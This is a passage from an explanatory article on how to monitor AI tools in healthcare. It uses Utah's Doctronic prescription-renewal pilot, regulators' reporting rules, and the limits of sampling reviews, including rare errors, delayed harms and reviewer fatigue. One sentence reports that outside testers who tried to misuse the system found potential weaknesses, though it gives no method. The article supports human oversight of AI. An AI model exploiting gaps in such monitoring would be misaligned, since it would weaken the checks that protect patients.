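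The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had heard about the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, noting that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, but later set up a joint working group with the board. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. Its initial term was due to end in October 2026, and the state had to decide whether to extend it. That month the state approved three more health pilots, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

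The published results therefore come entirely from the phase in which a physician could stop a bad renewal. They don't show how the system performs when it sends prescriptions straight to a pharmacy, or whether a monthly sample would catch a decline. The plans for the next phase are also unclear. The signed terms require physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases.

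### What regulators expect for medical AI

Utah sets unusually specific terms for its pilots of AI in diagnosis and treatment. Companies must send the state monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports on how often physicians agree with the AI. They must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the tool then returns to full physician review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says outside auditors also examine records of the tools' decisions.

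Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot. For products it regulates as medical devices, the FDA requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries, and it can approve in advance a company's plan for updating and retesting an AI model.

In the European Union, manufacturers must collect data on how their medical devices perform after sale, and Great Britain strengthened similar rules in June 2025. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to monitor each system's performance throughout its life, once the Act's high-risk rules apply.

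These rules mostly bind manufacturers, who see reported incidents from many hospitals but may not see errors that no one noticed. None of the rules specifies how many cases a hospital should check each month. A hospital that wants to know its error rate has to check a sample of its own cases.

### Errors that spot checks miss

A random sample is a poor way to find rare, severe errors. If a tool makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 cases, staff who check 50 cases a week have only a 23% chance of seeing one in a year. An organisation needs other defences against them, such as fixed rules that send risky cases to a person and an easy way for people outside the team to report a problem. In Utah's pilot, pharmacists can refer any renewal back to a physician. The organisation can also test the tool on invented dangerous cases. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's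 *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, outside testers who tried to misuse Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses, although the state believes the pilot's safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

Other errors become visible only later. A prescription renewal may look reasonable at first but damage the patient's kidneys over the next six months, and a badly drafted clause may cause no trouble until the parties have a dispute. A reviewer who judges the case a week after the decision will pass both. Reviewers can find these errors by going back to part of the sample after six months or a year and comparing the tool's answers with what happened. These later checks can't give an early warning, but they show whether the reviewers' early judgments are reliable.

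Reviewers may also become less careful, particularly after months of finding few errors. Suppose they catch 90% of errors at first and 60% a year later, while the tool's true error rate rises from 4% to 6%. The measured rate is 3.6% both times (0.9 × 4% and 0.6 × 6%), even though the true rate has risen by half.

An organisation can test for this by slipping a few cases with known answers into each batch, including some that are easy to get wrong. If reviewers get only 60% of the difficult ones right, the measured error rate is probably far too low. Short sessions, a change of reviewers every few months and the blind procedure described above should help.
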